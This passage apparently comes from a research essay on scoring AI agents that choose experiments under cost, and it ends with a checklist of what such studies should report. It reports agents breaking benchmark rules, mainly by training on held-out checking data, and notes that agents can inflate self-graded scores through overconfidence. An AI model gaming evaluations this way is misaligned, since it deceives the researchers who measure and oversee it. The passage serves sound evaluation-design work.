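A drawback of charging for thinking in dollars is that the bill depends on engineering as well as on how much the agent thinks. In preliminary runs, Jaffe and Sherburn made a small change that let their software reuse text the model had already processed. The cost of running the Researcher fell about fivefold, with no change in its measured performance. Token counts are easier to compare over time, although a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model.

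### How to get a good score without choosing well

A fixed habit can score well if it suits most of the tasks, as the script that always bought expensive research did on EcoAgent-Bench. Publishing the scores of a few such habits shows whether a benchmark has this problem. On the ablation studies, always removing all six components with five seeds scores 15.2%, far less than a random design within the budget.

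Vague answers can also distort scores, because the scoring software has to fill in what the agent left out. When an agent named only the component to target, it scored about 14% if the software favoured cheap designs and 37% if the software favoured expensive ones. Complete designs scored the same either way.

Agents can also break the rules. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the data meant for checking progress, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed each flagged case by hand and scored each affected run on its best remaining submission. Even an honest agent can benefit from noise by submitting many versions and keeping the one with the highest score, so TasteVal bases the final result on separate, hidden data. An agent graded on beliefs it supplies itself can inflate its score more easily, because becoming overconfident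 counts as gaining information.

Agreement with human judgement is weak evidence that a score avoids these problems. Arxidin and colleagues had 18 people with graduate research experience compare proposed experiments, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.73 with information per unit of cost. But 12 of the 18 finished all 60 comparisons in under ten minutes, which is less than ten seconds per comparison. People may also share a score's flaws, such as favouring informative tests that wouldn't change any decision.

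### A minimum to report

Most of what a reader needs is cheap to record while the agent is running and hard to reconstruct later. A study that scores an agent's choice of experiments should give at least:

- **The reference:** what it knows, how many steps it looks ahead, and how it was set up. The same table should include the scores of an agent that never tests, one that always buys the most expensive test and one that picks at random from what it can afford.
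- **The prices:** what each test costs, whether the agent could see the prices, and whether the ranking of agents survives doubling or halving them.
- **The payoff:** regret where the odds are known, and otherwise the final result at several levels of spending. Success rates should be separate for tasks where the agent should buy more evidence and tasks where it shouldn't.
- **The beliefs:** the agent's probabilities before each purchase, with its regret by those beliefs and by the reference's.
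- **The thinking:** tokens and dollars, listed separately from the cost of the tests.
- **The luck:** the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and how much the score changes when nothing but the random seed does.
- **The log:** every test, result and final answer, so that other researchers can score the same runs against a different reference.
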